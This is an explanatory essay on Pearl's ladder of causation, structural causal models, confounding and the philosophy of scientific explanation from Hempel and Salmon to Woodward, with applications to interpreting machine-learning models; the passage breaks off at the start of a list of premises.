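# What-Questions about Inputs versus Interventionist and Counterfactual Explanations

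## Three questions one can ask about inputs and outputs

Many explanations of how a system behaves relate its inputs to its outputs. An input is a quantity that goes into the system or describes its circumstances, such as the dose of a drug. An output is the quantity that someone wants to predict or explain, such as whether the patient survives. A statement that relates the two can answer any of three questions. The first is which inputs go with which outputs in what people have observed. The second is what would happen to the output if someone changed an input. The third is what the output would have been in a single past case had an input been different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl ordered these questions into levels that he named association, intervention and counterfactual. In ordinary speech people move from one question to the next without noticing, which can lead to serious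 mistakes because an accurate answer to the first can suggest an answer to the second that has the wrong sign.

### The model and the thing modelled

School grades supply a small example. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagine a researcher who wants to know how language skills and mathematical skills go together. She has records of students in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20, and fits a straight line to them:

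predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The number 12.55 is the average grade in Portuguese. The formula gives a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with that Portuguese grade and 12.00 for a student two points above it. The formula is a predictive model, which is a trained function that maps inputs to outputs. The students, their teachers, homes and examinations make up the target system, the part of the world that the inputs and outputs describe.

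Suppose someone asks what happens if a student's Portuguese grade goes up by two points. If the question is about the predictive model, the answer is arithmetic. Entering 14.55 instead of 12.55 raises the prediction by 1.54. If the question is about the target system, it concerns a student whom a tutor coaches in Portuguese until the grade has risen by two points, and the formula does not settle whether the maths grade will also rise. Better reading might help with word problems, or diligent students may do well in both subjects and coaching in one may not affect the other. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, readings of this kind show only associations. A more powerful model would not change that. When the researcher in their example trains a neural network on all the available student attributes, the mean squared error on held-out students falls from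 16.0 to 8.9, but the predictions are still about students who have not received such coaching.

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, writes f for the predictive model and M for the causal model of the world, but in practice people often confuse the two. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, discuss a tool that marks an applicant's age as important to a lending model's output. This does not show that age influences creditworthiness. Age need not even correlate with default, since the model may use it only to subtract age-related variation from other inputs that do predict default. Afroogh et al. conclude that explanation methods by default explain the model, not the world. This fairly describes what such methods compute, but words like "reason" and "decision factor" can lead a loan officer to take the result as a fact about borrowers.

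Each of the three questions can be asked about either the model or its target system. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places the question of which outputs of a language model are likely given a certain prompt on the lowest rung, although this question is about software rather than the world that the text describes. So for any explanation in terms of inputs and outputs, we still need to settle which system it is about and which question it answers.

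### Seeing, doing, imagining

Pearl and Mackenzie, in *The Book of Why* (2018), start with the example of a department store's marketing director who wants to know how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to also buy dental floss. The answer is the share of toothpaste buyers in the purchase records who also bought floss. That share is a conditional probability, written in general as P(y | x), the probability that the output Y is y given that the input X is observed to be x. A question with an answer of this form is a What-question, and Pearl's shorthand for it is "What is?"

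The director then asks what will happen to floss sales if the store doubles the price of toothpaste. The sales records may include months when toothpaste cost twice as much, but they are a poor guide. The price may have been high in those months because of a shortage, and every other shop would have raised its price too. If the store doubles its price on its own in a normal month, customers can go to a cheaper shop. The director is asking about setting the price regardless of what the market is doing, which Pearl writes as P(y | do(x)). Here do(x) stands for an intervention, in which someone sets X to the value x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The shorthand for this kind of question is "What if?"

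The third rung covers questions about past events, with the shorthand "Why?" Suppose a person took an aspirin and their headache went away. To tell whether the aspirin was the cause, one has to know whether the headache would have gone away without it, in this person and on this occasion. Pearl's short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives the symbol P(y_x | x′, y′) for the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′. In the aspirin example, x′ is taking the aspirin, y′ is the headache going away, and x is not taking the aspirin.

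These labels are convenient but slightly misleading. "What happens if we double the price?" begins with "what" but belongs on the second rung. Karimi classifies questions differently, using "What?" for questions about the structure of a data set, "How?" for questions about the workings of a predictive model and "Why (not)?" for questions about single decisions. The notation is a safer guide than the opening word. A question is a What-question if its answer has the form P(y | x), with no variable changed by intervention.

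The rungs are ordered by what one must know to answer their questions. Someone who can answer counterfactual questions about the toothpaste can also answer the director's question about the price, by asking what would happen if the price had been twice its current value. Someone who can predict the results of interventions can also recover the associations, by predicting what one would observe without intervening. But knowledge from a lower rung is generally not enough to answer questions on a higher one. One cannot determine the effect of a new price from sales records alone, or determine from a drug experiment what would have happened to the patients who took the drug if they had not, since nobody can run the same patients through the trial again.

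The scheme goes back to Pearl's book *Causality* (2000). Its opening chapter, *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, distinguishes three questions about a sprinkler and a pavement: whether the pavement would be slippery if we find the sprinkler off, whether it would be slippery if we make sure the sprinkler is off, and whether, on a day when the sprinkler is on and the pavement is not slippery, it would have been slippery with the sprinkler off. Pearl called these predictions, interventions and counterfactuals, and ranked them by how detailed our knowledge must be to answer them. The popular name, the Ladder of Causation, and the three verbs seeing, doing and imagining come from his 2018 book with Mackenzie. The idea of representing an intervention as a change to an equation is older. The economist Trygve Haavelmo did this in 1943, and Robert Strotz and Herman Wold wrote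 of "wiping out" equations in 1960. Pearl's scheme is still standard, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) reprints the table of the three levels nearly unchanged.

### Equations for how values arise

A table of frequencies is enough to define P(y | x). The other two symbols need more, and Pearl proposes defining them with a structural causal model. This is a set of equations for how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved background factors, together with probabilities for those factors.

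The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the equations with a gas grill. The gas level equals the connection (1 if the gas is connected, 0 if not) times the knob setting (0 to 3). The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not). How well the meat cooks equals the flame times the meat variable (1 if there is meat on the grill, 0 if not). With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Each equation has a direction, with the effect on the left and its causes on the right. One could use algebra to solve for the gas level in terms of the flame, but the new equation would wrongly describe the flame as a cause of the gas level.

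The formal definition adds chance. For Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, a structural causal model is a list of four items, M = ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. U is the set of background factors, whose values come from outside the model. V is the set of variables V₁, …, Vₙ that the model accounts for. F contains one function for each of them,

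vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the variables in V that directly affect Vᵢ (its "parents") and uᵢ for the values of the background factors that do. P(U) gives a probability to each combination of background factors. In many applications one such combination amounts to one individual, say a patient, with everything relevant that the model leaves unobserved. To this definition Bareinboim and colleagues add the assumption that there are no loops, in which a variable affects itself by way of others. Once the background factors have their values, the equations therefore yield all the remaining values one after another. To find the probability of an observation such as Y = y, one adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to it. That is how the model generates the quantities on the first rung.

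An intervention replaces the equation for X with the constant X = x, "leaving all other equations unchanged" (*The Causal Description Gap*, 2026). The probabilities of the background factors also stay the same. P(y | do(x)) is then the total probability of the combinations of background factors for which the altered equations give Y = y.

Someone might pour kerosene on the grill and light it with a match, so that the flame is low whatever the gas level. Flame = 1 then replaces the equation for the flame, and the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, because changing the flame can change its effects but not its causes. A passer-by who sees a low flame on an ordinary evening, without knowing where the knob is set, can rightly conclude that the gas is low, but someone who made the flame low with kerosene can't infer the gas level from it.

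The same operation applies to economic policy. Pearl's chapter in *Causality* describes a market with two equations. One gives the quantity that households buy at a given price and income, and the other gives the price that producers set at a given quantity and wage. Price and quantity affect each other, so the model contains a loop, which Pearl's framework allows. If the government fixes the price at p₀, P = p₀ replaces the producers' equation and the households' equation stays the same. The coefficient on price in the households' equation is then how much demand changes when the government changes the price by one unit, which differs from the change in demand that accompanies an observed one-unit change in price.

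The notation do(x) presupposes that one can change a single mechanism and leave the other equations the same. This is a substantial assumption, and whether it holds depends on the market and the policy. When consumers expect shortages under price controls and start to hoard, for example, the households' equation changes too. Pearl's answer is to model their expectations explicitly with further equations. That is reasonable, but someone has to know about the hoarding beforehand.

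### Common causes

Seeing and doing often give different probabilities because of a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. Bareinboim and colleagues give a toy example with two dice. Someone rolls them out of sight and announces only their sum, X, and their difference, Y. The difference is zero in six of the 36 possible rolls, so P(Y = 0) = 1/6. If the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If the announcer instead reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, that is the intervention do(X = 2). The false report doesn't change the dice, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is still 1/6. The dice are the confounder here, and a true sum is informative about the difference only because the dice determine both.

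Common causes are harder to see in medicine. In *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025) contrast two questions about COVID-19: whether the kind of people who have had several severe infections have a higher risk of stroke, and whether several severe infections increase the risk of stroke. The answer may be yes to the first and no to the second if these people have more of the usual risk factors for stroke and some of those factors also make infection more likely. The first question compares two groups of people as they are, while the second compares the same people under two conditions, only one of which each person has experienced.

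A randomised trial gets round this by letting something like a coin flip decide who takes a drug. The flip replaces the equation that normally governs treatment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, education and health insurance normally influence who takes a drug but no longer do so in the trial. Outside trials, doctors have reasons for choosing whom to treat. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* says that confounding by indication occurs when the reason for a prescription, such as the severity of the disease, is itself associated with the outcome. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, it will look worse than it is. The bias can also run the other way and make a harmful drug look very good.

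### A drug that goes with survival and lowers it

Bareinboim and colleagues construct such a case. Their model has three observed variables: hypertension (Z), treatment with a drug (X) and survival (Y). It also has four mutually independent background factors, each of which is either 1 or 0. The most important is U_r, a natural resistance to the disease, which a quarter of the population has. The other three, U_z, U_x and U_y, cover all other influences on Z, X and Y respectively, and equal 1 with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. The three equations are as follows.

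- Hypertension: Z = 1 if the patient is resistant and U_z = 1. So 95 per cent of resistant patients have the symptom, and nobody else does.
- Treatment: doctors try to counter the symptom with the drug. A patient with hypertension gets it if U_x = 1, which happens 90 per cent of the time. A patient without hypertension gets it if U_x = 0, which happens 10 per cent of the time.
- Survival: a resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and one who does not take it survives if U_y = 1, with probability 0.7. A patient without resistance who takes the drug dies, and one who does not take it survives if U_y = 0, with probability 0.3.

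The drug therefore raises resistant patients' chance of survival from 0.7 to 1 and lowers all other patients' chance from 0.3 to 0. Hypertension has no influence on survival and matters only because doctors act on it.

Of 1,000 patients, on average, 250 have resistance, and 237.5 of those have hypertension while 12.5 do not. The drug goes to 90 per cent of those with hypertension and 10 per cent of those without, so 213.75 + 1.25 = 215 of the patients with resistance get it. None of the 750 patients without resistance has hypertension, so 10 per cent of them, or 75, get the drug. The remaining figures follow from the survival equation.

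| | Took the drug | Survivors among them | Did not take it | Survivors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant (250) | 215 | 215 | 35 | 24.5 |
| Not resistant (750) | 75 | 0 | 675 | 202.5 |
| All (1,000) | 290 | 215 | 710 | 227 |

An analyst who has only records of treatment and survival sees just the bottom row. Among those who took the drug, 215 of 290 survived, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.74. Among those who did not, 227 of 710 survived, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.32. The drug appears to raise the chance of survival by 0.42. The two probabilities are correct and useful answers to a What-question. For example, an insurer who knows only that a patient from this population took the drug should put the patient's chance of survival at 0.74.

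Next, a public health official orders everyone to take the drug. X = 1 replaces the treatment equation, and the other two equations stay the same. The order does not change how common resistance is. The 250 resistant patients survive and the 750 others die, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.25. If the official bans the drug instead, X = 0 replaces the treatment equation. Then 70 per cent of the 250 resistant patients and 30 per cent of the 750 others survive, for a total of 175 + 225 = 400, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.40. On average, the drug lowers the chance of survival by 0.15.

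Let r be the share of resistant patients in a group. If the whole group takes the drug, its survival rate is 1 × r + 0 × (1 − r), or r. If nobody takes it, the rate is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r. The drug therefore does harm on average in any group where r is below one half. In the whole population r is 0.25, and the formulas give the interventional figures, 0.25 and 0.40. The analyst's records instead compare two different groups. Among the patients who took the drug r is 215/290, or 0.74, and among those who did not it is 35/710, or about 0.05. With these values, the formulas give survival rates of 0.74 and 0.32. The drug acts the same way in both calculations, but the sign of the difference reverses because the doctors, by treating hypertension, gave the drug to nearly all the patients who were likely to survive anyway. Resistance is the confounder because it affects survival directly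 and affects treatment through the symptom.

Under the doctors' ordinary practice, 442 patients in 1,000 survive, more than under either of the official's orders, because the symptom happens to mark the people whom the drug helps. If someone mistakes 0.74 for the drug's effect and extends the treatment to everybody, the number of survivors falls to 250. These figures are invented and chosen so that the sign of the effect flips. In most real cases, confounding may only inflate or shrink an effect. But the gap between observation and intervention does not depend on the choice of numbers, since Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that for almost all structural causal models, observations alone do not determine the results of interventions.

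The third-rung question is whether the patients in this population who died without taking the drug would have lived if they had taken it. The figure of 0.25 doesn't answer this, because it holds for the whole population, and the share of resistant patients can differ in the selected group who died without the drug. A trial couldn't test these patients directly either, because they can no longer be treated. The model does determine an answer, which one finds by working out what each patient's death implies about their background factors.

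## Whether saying which inputs go with which outputs is an explanation

An analyst who reports that 74 per cent of the patients who took the drug survived has answered a What-question correctly. For decades before Pearl ranked the three kinds of question, philosophers of science argued over whether such an answer also explains anything, and people still use the test cases from that debate.

### Three numbers that report an association

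Suppose someone records on each of 1,000 days whether a barometer falls sharply and whether a storm follows.

| | Days | Days with a storm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls | 200 | 109 | 0.545 |
| Barometer does not fall | 800 | 51 | 0.064 |
| All days | 1,000 | 160 | 0.160 |

The conditional probability P(storm | fall) is 109/200, or 0.545. A regression coefficient is the slope of the straight line that best fits the data, like the 0.77 in the formula for school grades. When the input can only be 1 or 0, the slope equals the difference between two conditional probabilities, here 0.545 − 0.064 = 0.481. The correlation coefficient measures the strength of the association on a scale from −1 to 1. It equals the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The covariance here is the share of days with both a fall and a storm minus the share expected if the two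 were independent (0.109 − 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.077), which gives a correlation of 0.53.

All three numbers come from the same four counts, and none of them indicates a direction. The correlation is 0.53 whichever variable comes first. Reversing the regression to predict the barometer from the storm gives a slope of 0.57, which differs from 0.481 only because storms are rarer than falls of the barometer.

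### Other uses of "what"

Pearl's "What is?" asks for numbers of this kind. Two writers on the explanation of machine-learning models use "what" differently.

Carlos Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adapts David Marr's scheme for studying vision. A question about what a computing system does asks for the function f that takes its input states to its output states. For a program that assesses loans, the answer gives the value of the variable RISK for every combination of INCOME, D.O.B. and HOME_ADDRESS. A question about why the system does this asks which regularity in the environment f corresponds to, such as how real applicants' incomes and ages relate to the risk of lending to them. Zednik illustrates the difference with a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It sorted the photographs correctly, but it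 did so by the weather, because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud.

Pearl's ladder ranks intervention above association, which nearly reverses the order one might expect for the What-question and the why-question. Someone who knows the whole of f can work out what the program would return for any input a clerk might type in, and so can predict the result of an intervention on the input. The answer to Zednik's why-question is a correlation in the environment, so the why-question is a What-question about the target system.

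Karimi asks two "What?" questions: what explains the distribution of the data, and what underlying factors generate it. Clustering records or estimating how common each kind is is relevant to the first. Karimi places both questions on the lowest rung of the ladder of causation, but the second doesn't belong there, because different causes can generate the same frequencies. Karimi counts an answer as correct if it agrees with the true structural causal model, which fits a wider argument that explanation requires such a model.

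Ordinary usage also separates asking for a fact from asking for an explanation. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon recounts how Sylvain Bromberger, in 1962, compared asking what the height of Kilimanjaro is with asking why tea kettles hum just before the water boils. Someone can tell you the height, but nobody would say that they had explained it to you. Bromberger could list possible answers to the first question, since the height must be between 100 and 30,000 feet, but he already had reason to reject every answer he could think of to the second. By this test, a request for P(y | x) is never a request for an explanation, since the answer has to be a number between 0 and 1.

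Asking which inputs go with which outputs is asking a what-question, but a well-chosen collection of numbers describing those associations might still answer a why-question. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz 2024) takes a scientific explanation to be an answer to a why-question and allows for statistical and mathematical explanations that cite no causes. The most thorough attempt to build explanations out of associations is Wesley Salmon's, published in 1971.

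### Explanation as a list of relevant factors

Salmon was arguing against Carl Hempel, whose view then dominated the field. Hempel held that to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected. On his view, an explanation is an argument with true premises, at least one of them a law of nature, and the event as its conclusion. For example, a crystal of rock salt turns a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt and all sodium salts turn flames yellow. If the law is statistical, the premises must make the event highly probable. This law-based account does not require the premises to mention a cause.

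Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, offers a counterexample. John Jones has not become pregnant this year, for he has regularly taken his wife's birth control pills, and every man who does that avoids pregnancy. The premises are true, the generalisation has no exceptions and the conclusion follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that there is no generally accepted account of laws to support the reply that this generalisation is not a law. In a statistical version of the example, a man takes vitamin C and gets over his cold within a week, as almost everyone with a cold does. In both cases the outcome was just as probable without the cited fact, so the argument fails as an explanation, even though the irrelevant premise does not weaken it as an argument.

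Salmon therefore built his own account on relevance. Within a population A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | A).

On Salmon's account, an answer to why a particular member of A has B should give the probability of B in A as a whole, a division of A into cells with the probability of B in each, and the cell to which this member belongs. Each cell must be homogeneous, meaning that no further factor changes the probability of B within it, except factors that can only be established by looking at the outcome. No two cells may have the same probability. For pregnancy, a simple division separates women who take the pill, women who do not, and men. Men have a probability of zero whether or not they take the pill, so they all share a cell, and the pill is not part of the explanation of why John Jones does not become pregnant. Salmon's account therefore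 handles a case on which the law-based account fails.

Salmon's account also covers improbable events. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an infection that penicillin helps to cure unless the strain is resistant. Treatment and resistance allow four combinations, which reduce to two cells, one for treated patients with a non-resistant strain and one for everybody else. Suppose the chance of a quick recovery in the first cell is only 0.2. For Salmon, belonging to that cell still explains a patient's quick recovery, and it would equally explain a slow one. Many readers find this hard to accept. Salmon's best argument for it comes from radioactive decay. An atom of uranium-238 has a tiny chance of decaying in any given minute, and according to physics nothing distinguishes the atom that does decay from the others, so there is nothing more to find out once we know that it was a uranium atom.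 The argument is much weaker for patients, who differ in many ways that doctors have yet to discover.

Salmon writes that someone with the full list of factors and probabilities knows which outcomes to bet on and at what odds, and he asks, "What more could one ask of an explanation?" His method does very well in the earlier example of the drug that lowers survival. Once resistance and treatment divide the patients into four homogeneous cells, hypertension is no longer a relevant factor. But this division requires a record of who is resistant. Without one, hypertension would still count as relevant, although it has no influence on survival.

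### The barometer and the storm

A falling barometer raises the probability of a storm from 0.16 to 0.545, so it is statistically relevant. Yet it does not explain the storm, since both result from a drop in atmospheric pressure across the region. The law-based account cannot exclude the barometer if its fall is a reliable enough sign. Salmon can exclude it with a method he took from Hans Reichenbach, which requires a record of the pressure on the same 1,000 days.

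| | Days | Days with a storm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure drops, barometer falls | 180 | 108 | 0.60 |
| Pressure drops, barometer sticks | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| No pressure drop, barometer falls anyway | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| No pressure drop, barometer does not fall | 780 | 39 | 0.05 |

Once we know whether the pressure dropped, the barometer makes no difference. Salmon says that a factor D screens off C from B in A when

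P(B | A, C, D) = P(B | A, D) ≠ P(B | A, C).

The chance of a storm is 0.60 on days when the pressure dropped, and it is still 0.60 on days when the barometer fell as well, so the pressure drop screens off the barometer's fall. The barometer's fall does not screen off the pressure drop. Among the days when the barometer fell, the chance of a storm is 0.545 overall, but it is 0.60 if the pressure dropped and 0.05 if it did not. Salmon's rule is to discard any factor that another one screens off, so the explanation keeps the pressure drop and omits the barometer's fall.

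He also proposes a measure of how mixed a population is: four times the variance of the probabilities in its homogeneous cells. The measure is 0 if the population is already homogeneous. It reaches 1 for an even mixture of tosses with a two-headed coin and tosses with a two-tailed one. If pressure is the only relevant factor here, the value for the 1,000 days is

4 × [0.2 × (0.60 − 0.16)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.16)²] ≈ 0.19.

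The same calculation with the barometer's two groups gives 0.15. The cause sorts stormy days from calm ones better than the symptom does.

This is the best result for the associational side, because Salmon excludes the barometer from the explanation without using the notion of a cause. But this depends on someone having measured the pressure. With only the first table, he can't exclude the barometer, and he grants that a symptom seems to have real explanatory value as long as nobody knows that it is only a symptom.

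More seriously, screening off removes causes as well as symptoms. In Salmon's measles example, the virus screens off both the patient's spots and the patient's exposure to someone with the disease. The spots are a symptom, but the exposure is how the patient caught the virus, and a health officer trying to stop an outbreak would want to know about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point that a common cause with two effects implies the same relations of relevance as a chain in which one effect produces the supposed common cause, which then produces the other effect.

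The four rows of the table would therefore also fit a world in which the falling needle lowers the pressure over the whole region and the low pressure brings storms. We cannot distinguish that world from ours by any calculation from the table, even though jamming the needle so that it never fell would reduce the number of stormy days from 160 in 1,000 to about 64 in that world and leave it at 160 in ours.

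### The flagpole and its shadow

The sun stands 30 degrees above the horizon and shines on a flagpole 10 metres high. Since light travels in straight lines, the shadow is 10/tan 30°, or 17.3 metres long. This derivation meets Hempel's conditions and seems to explain the length of the shadow. But one can also calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length, as 17.3 × tan 30° = 10 metres. This second derivation uses the same law and meets the same conditions, yet nobody thinks a pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow.

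Requiring explanations to cite earlier events would not have been enough to fix Hempel's account. It would rule out explaining an eclipse by the moon's position a week later, which his conditions also allow. But a barometer falls before a storm, so the account would still allow the barometer's fall to explain the storm. Salmon reports that Hempel considered this requirement and declined to add it.

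Statistical relevance has no direction either. Whenever C raises the probability of B, B raises the probability of C, so the shadow is as relevant to the pole as the pole is to the shadow. In 1971 Salmon hoped that screening off would supply the direction. In his example, a theatre company's leading man and leading lady both fall ill after eating spoiled food, and the performance is cancelled. The meal, not the cancellation, explains the joint illness, so the meal should screen off the cancellation, which means that once we know about the meal, learning of the cancellation should not change the probability that the actors are ill. It usually does change it, because spoiled food does not always make people ill, and the cancellation is further evidence that it did.

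Here Salmon writes that "experiment must be admitted". An experimenter can keep the play running with substitutes who never eat with the cast, or cancel it when everyone is well. If the experimenter decides whether the play goes on, the actors are just as likely to be ill after a bad meal either way. An experimenter can also remove the flagpole's shadow with lamps or mirrors, and the pole will still be there.

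This yields the right direction, but only by bringing in an intervention, whereas Salmon had set out to explain events by statistical relevance alone. He now uses probabilities from Pearl's second rung, P(illness | meal, do(cancellation)), instead of those observed on ordinary days. The flagpole is therefore a counterexample to the law-based account and also to any account that uses only observed frequencies. James Woodward later made such interventions central to his own theory, on which a factor explains an outcome only if changing the factor would change the outcome.

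### What Salmon gave up

In 1971 Salmon admitted that he would have serious misgivings about his account if nobody managed to analyse causation in statistical terms. In *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, Salmon (1978) withdrew the account's main claim. He no longer thought that a list of relevant factors was a complete explanation, "or much of anything in the way of an explanation".

One of Salmon's examples was leukaemia among soldiers who had watched an American nuclear test, code-named Smokey, at close range in 1957. Eight of the 2,235 men developed the disease, which is less than 0.4 per cent but more than one would normally expect. A soldier's distance from the explosion is statistically relevant to his disease. Salmon held that to understand why the soldier fell ill, we also need to know that radiation crossed that distance and changed cells in his body. Similarly, sailors before Newton knew exactly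 how the tides varied with the moon, and rightly believed that they did not understand why.

According to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, Salmon had concluded by 1984 that explanatory relevance is irreducibly causal. In the 1978 paper, Salmon kept the relevant factors and their probabilities as a necessary part of explaining an event, and added a causal explanation of why those factors are relevant. He also kept the view that improbable events have explanations. Philosophers still dispute whether every explanation is causal, and Salmon's change of mind does not show that it is. The barometer and flagpole examples show only that a reliable association can be the wrong answer when a person asks why a storm came or why a pole has a certain height.

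### Prediction, detection and hypotheses

Salmon's remark about betting describes well what associations are good for. Someone deciding whether to hang out the washing needs only the first table, in which the chance of a storm is 0.545 after the barometer falls and 0.064 otherwise. It doesn't matter to them that the barometer has no effect on the weather.

Associations also let people detect what they cannot observe directly, and an effect can be as useful for this as a cause. A doctor recognises measles by the spots. A surveyor can work out a flagpole's height from its shadow. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, gives the example of a gun's bang and muzzle flash, neither of which causes the other. A person who sees the flash from a distance can still conclude that someone has fired and that a bang will follow.

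Finally, an unexpected association gives investigators something to look into. Suppose each of the two leading actors is ill on one day in 100. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on one day in 10,000. If both are ill on one day in 500 instead, chance is a poor explanation. The remaining possibilities, according to Salmon, are that one illness leads to the other or that the two have a common cause. The company cannot tell from the counts which is right, but it has a reason to have the two actors eat separately for a while and see whether they still fall ill together.

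## Explaining by what would change under intervention

When the theatre company has its two leading actors eat separately, it changes a possible cause to see whether the outcome changes too. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) builds a theory of explanation on such changes. Hempel required an explanation to show that the outcome was to be expected. Woodward also wants it to show how the outcome would differ if the conditions it cites were different. He calls a question about such differences a what-if-things-had-been-different question.

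### The field around a charged wire

Woodward's main example comes from physics. A long straight wire carries electric charge spread evenly along its length, and someone asks why the electric field near the wire is as strong as it is. The textbook answer divides the wire into many short segments and treats each as a point charge. By Coulomb's law, the contribution of a point charge falls with the square of the distance. Adding up all the contributions gives

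E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where E is the strength of the field, λ the charge per metre, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant of nature.

This derivation meets Hempel's conditions, since it deduces the outcome from a law. It also shows that doubling the charge would double the field and that moving twice as far away would halve it. The same method works for other shapes. Outside a charged sphere the field is Q / (4πε₀r²), where Q is the total charge and r the distance from the centre, so doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter. The derivation leaves out whether the wire is copper or iron, because swapping the metals would make no difference.

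According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, a causal explanation of why E has the value e needs a generalisation E = f(C) and the actual value of C, which together imply e. The generalisation must also give the right value of E for at least some other values that an intervention might give C.

Woodward calls these what-if questions counterfactual because one can ask them about changes that nobody ever makes. They belong on the second rung of Pearl's ladder. The 1997 paper deals only with regularities and population averages, for which P(y | do(x)) is enough.

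### Four conditions on an intervention

Someone wants to know whether X affects Y, and some process I changes X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions that the process must meet to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y.

1. I alone fixes the value of X, which no longer depends on its usual causes. An experimenter who gives people random amounts of money on top of their wages breaks this condition. Their total income still depends partly on their education, which may affect the outcome by other routes. Experiments like this can still be informative if the extra money is uncorrelated with the usual causes of income, and statisticians call them soft interventions.
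2. I affects Y, if at all, only through X. Suppose a doctor hands out a useless drug and the patients recover faster because they expect it to work. Taking the drug then goes with recovery, although the drug itself does nothing.
3. No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X. Suppose an experimenter reads the atmospheric pressure and chooses to set a barometer's needle low whenever the pressure is low. Storms will tend to follow the low settings, although the needle has no effect on the weather.
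4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y. In 1997 Woodward worded this as a ban on any correlation between I and those other causes, because he thinks that correlations can arise without a causal connection. Suppose a hospital draws a date by lot and gives a drug to every patient who arrives after it, and a heatwave happens to end on the same day. The later patients may do better because of the weather.

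A large randomised trial comes close to meeting all four conditions if the comparison group gets dummy pills and everyone takes what they are given. A free choice is not enough. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. But the experimenter with the barometer sets the needle freely, and storms follow her settings only because she looked at the pressure before choosing them. A natural process with the right causal history also meets the conditions without any human involvement, and scientists call such cases natural experiments.

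### Invariance and depth

Suppose every coin in a woman's pocket is a dime. That generalisation stays true when the weather changes, but it fails when she puts a penny in her pocket, because the penny does not turn into a dime. Woodward calls a generalisation invariant under an intervention if it still holds when the intervention changes the conditions that appear in it. The generalisation about the coins is not invariant, so being in her pocket does not explain why a coin is a dime.

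The same test separates two uses of a regression formula. Suppose a botanist fits

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + U

to records of plants, where U covers everything unrecorded. The formula may only summarise the records. It explains the plants' heights if giving a plant one more litre of water, and changing nothing else, would change its height by a₁. Nobody expects this to hold for a flooded plant or for one heated to 1,000°C. Woodward thinks the formula can still explain heights within the range where it holds, just as Coulomb's law explains the field around the wire although it fails at very small distances. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, makes this the basis of explanation in fields with few strict laws. A generalisation can be invariant even if it has exceptions, and invariance comes in degrees.

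Woodward uses those degrees to measure how deep an explanation is. Galileo's law, v = gt, gives a speed of 9.8 metres per second for a body one second after it is dropped near the ground. Newton's law of gravitation gives the same figure and also shows how it depends on the Earth's mass and the body's distance from the Earth's centre. A body released one Earth radius above the surface would reach only a quarter of that speed after a second, about 2.5 metres per second. Newton's explanation is deeper because it answers more questions about the same outcome. An explanation does not become deeper just by covering more kinds of system. Joining Galileo's law to Boyle's law about gases produces a statement that applies to both falling bodies and gases, but it adds nothing new about what the pressure of a gas depends on.

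One objection is that this measure favours endless detail. A description of every molecule in a smoker's lungs would answer more questions than the statement that smoking causes lung cancer. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's account favours explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are nearly empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that detail has a drawback in the smoking example, because any single carcinogen explains only some cases of lung cancer, while smoking makes a difference to most of them. This is a good reason to cite smoking, but it does not give a general rule for choosing the right level.

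### The pole, the needle and the pills

Woodward's account gives the expected results in the three test cases. Sawing the flagpole in half halves its shadow, while removing the shadow with a lamp leaves the pole unchanged, so the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse. Turning a barometer's needle by hand does not cause or prevent a storm. John Jones will not become pregnant whether or not he takes the pills.

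Salmon's method also excluded the pills, and it excluded the barometer when the pressure was recorded. But in the measles example it discarded the patient's exposure along with the spots. Woodward's test separates exposure from spots, because keeping a child away from an infected playmate lowers the chance of measles, while covering the spots with make-up does not.

### The argument against stopping at associations

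The case for explaining by interventions rests on three premises.

- To explain an outcome is to show what it depends on.
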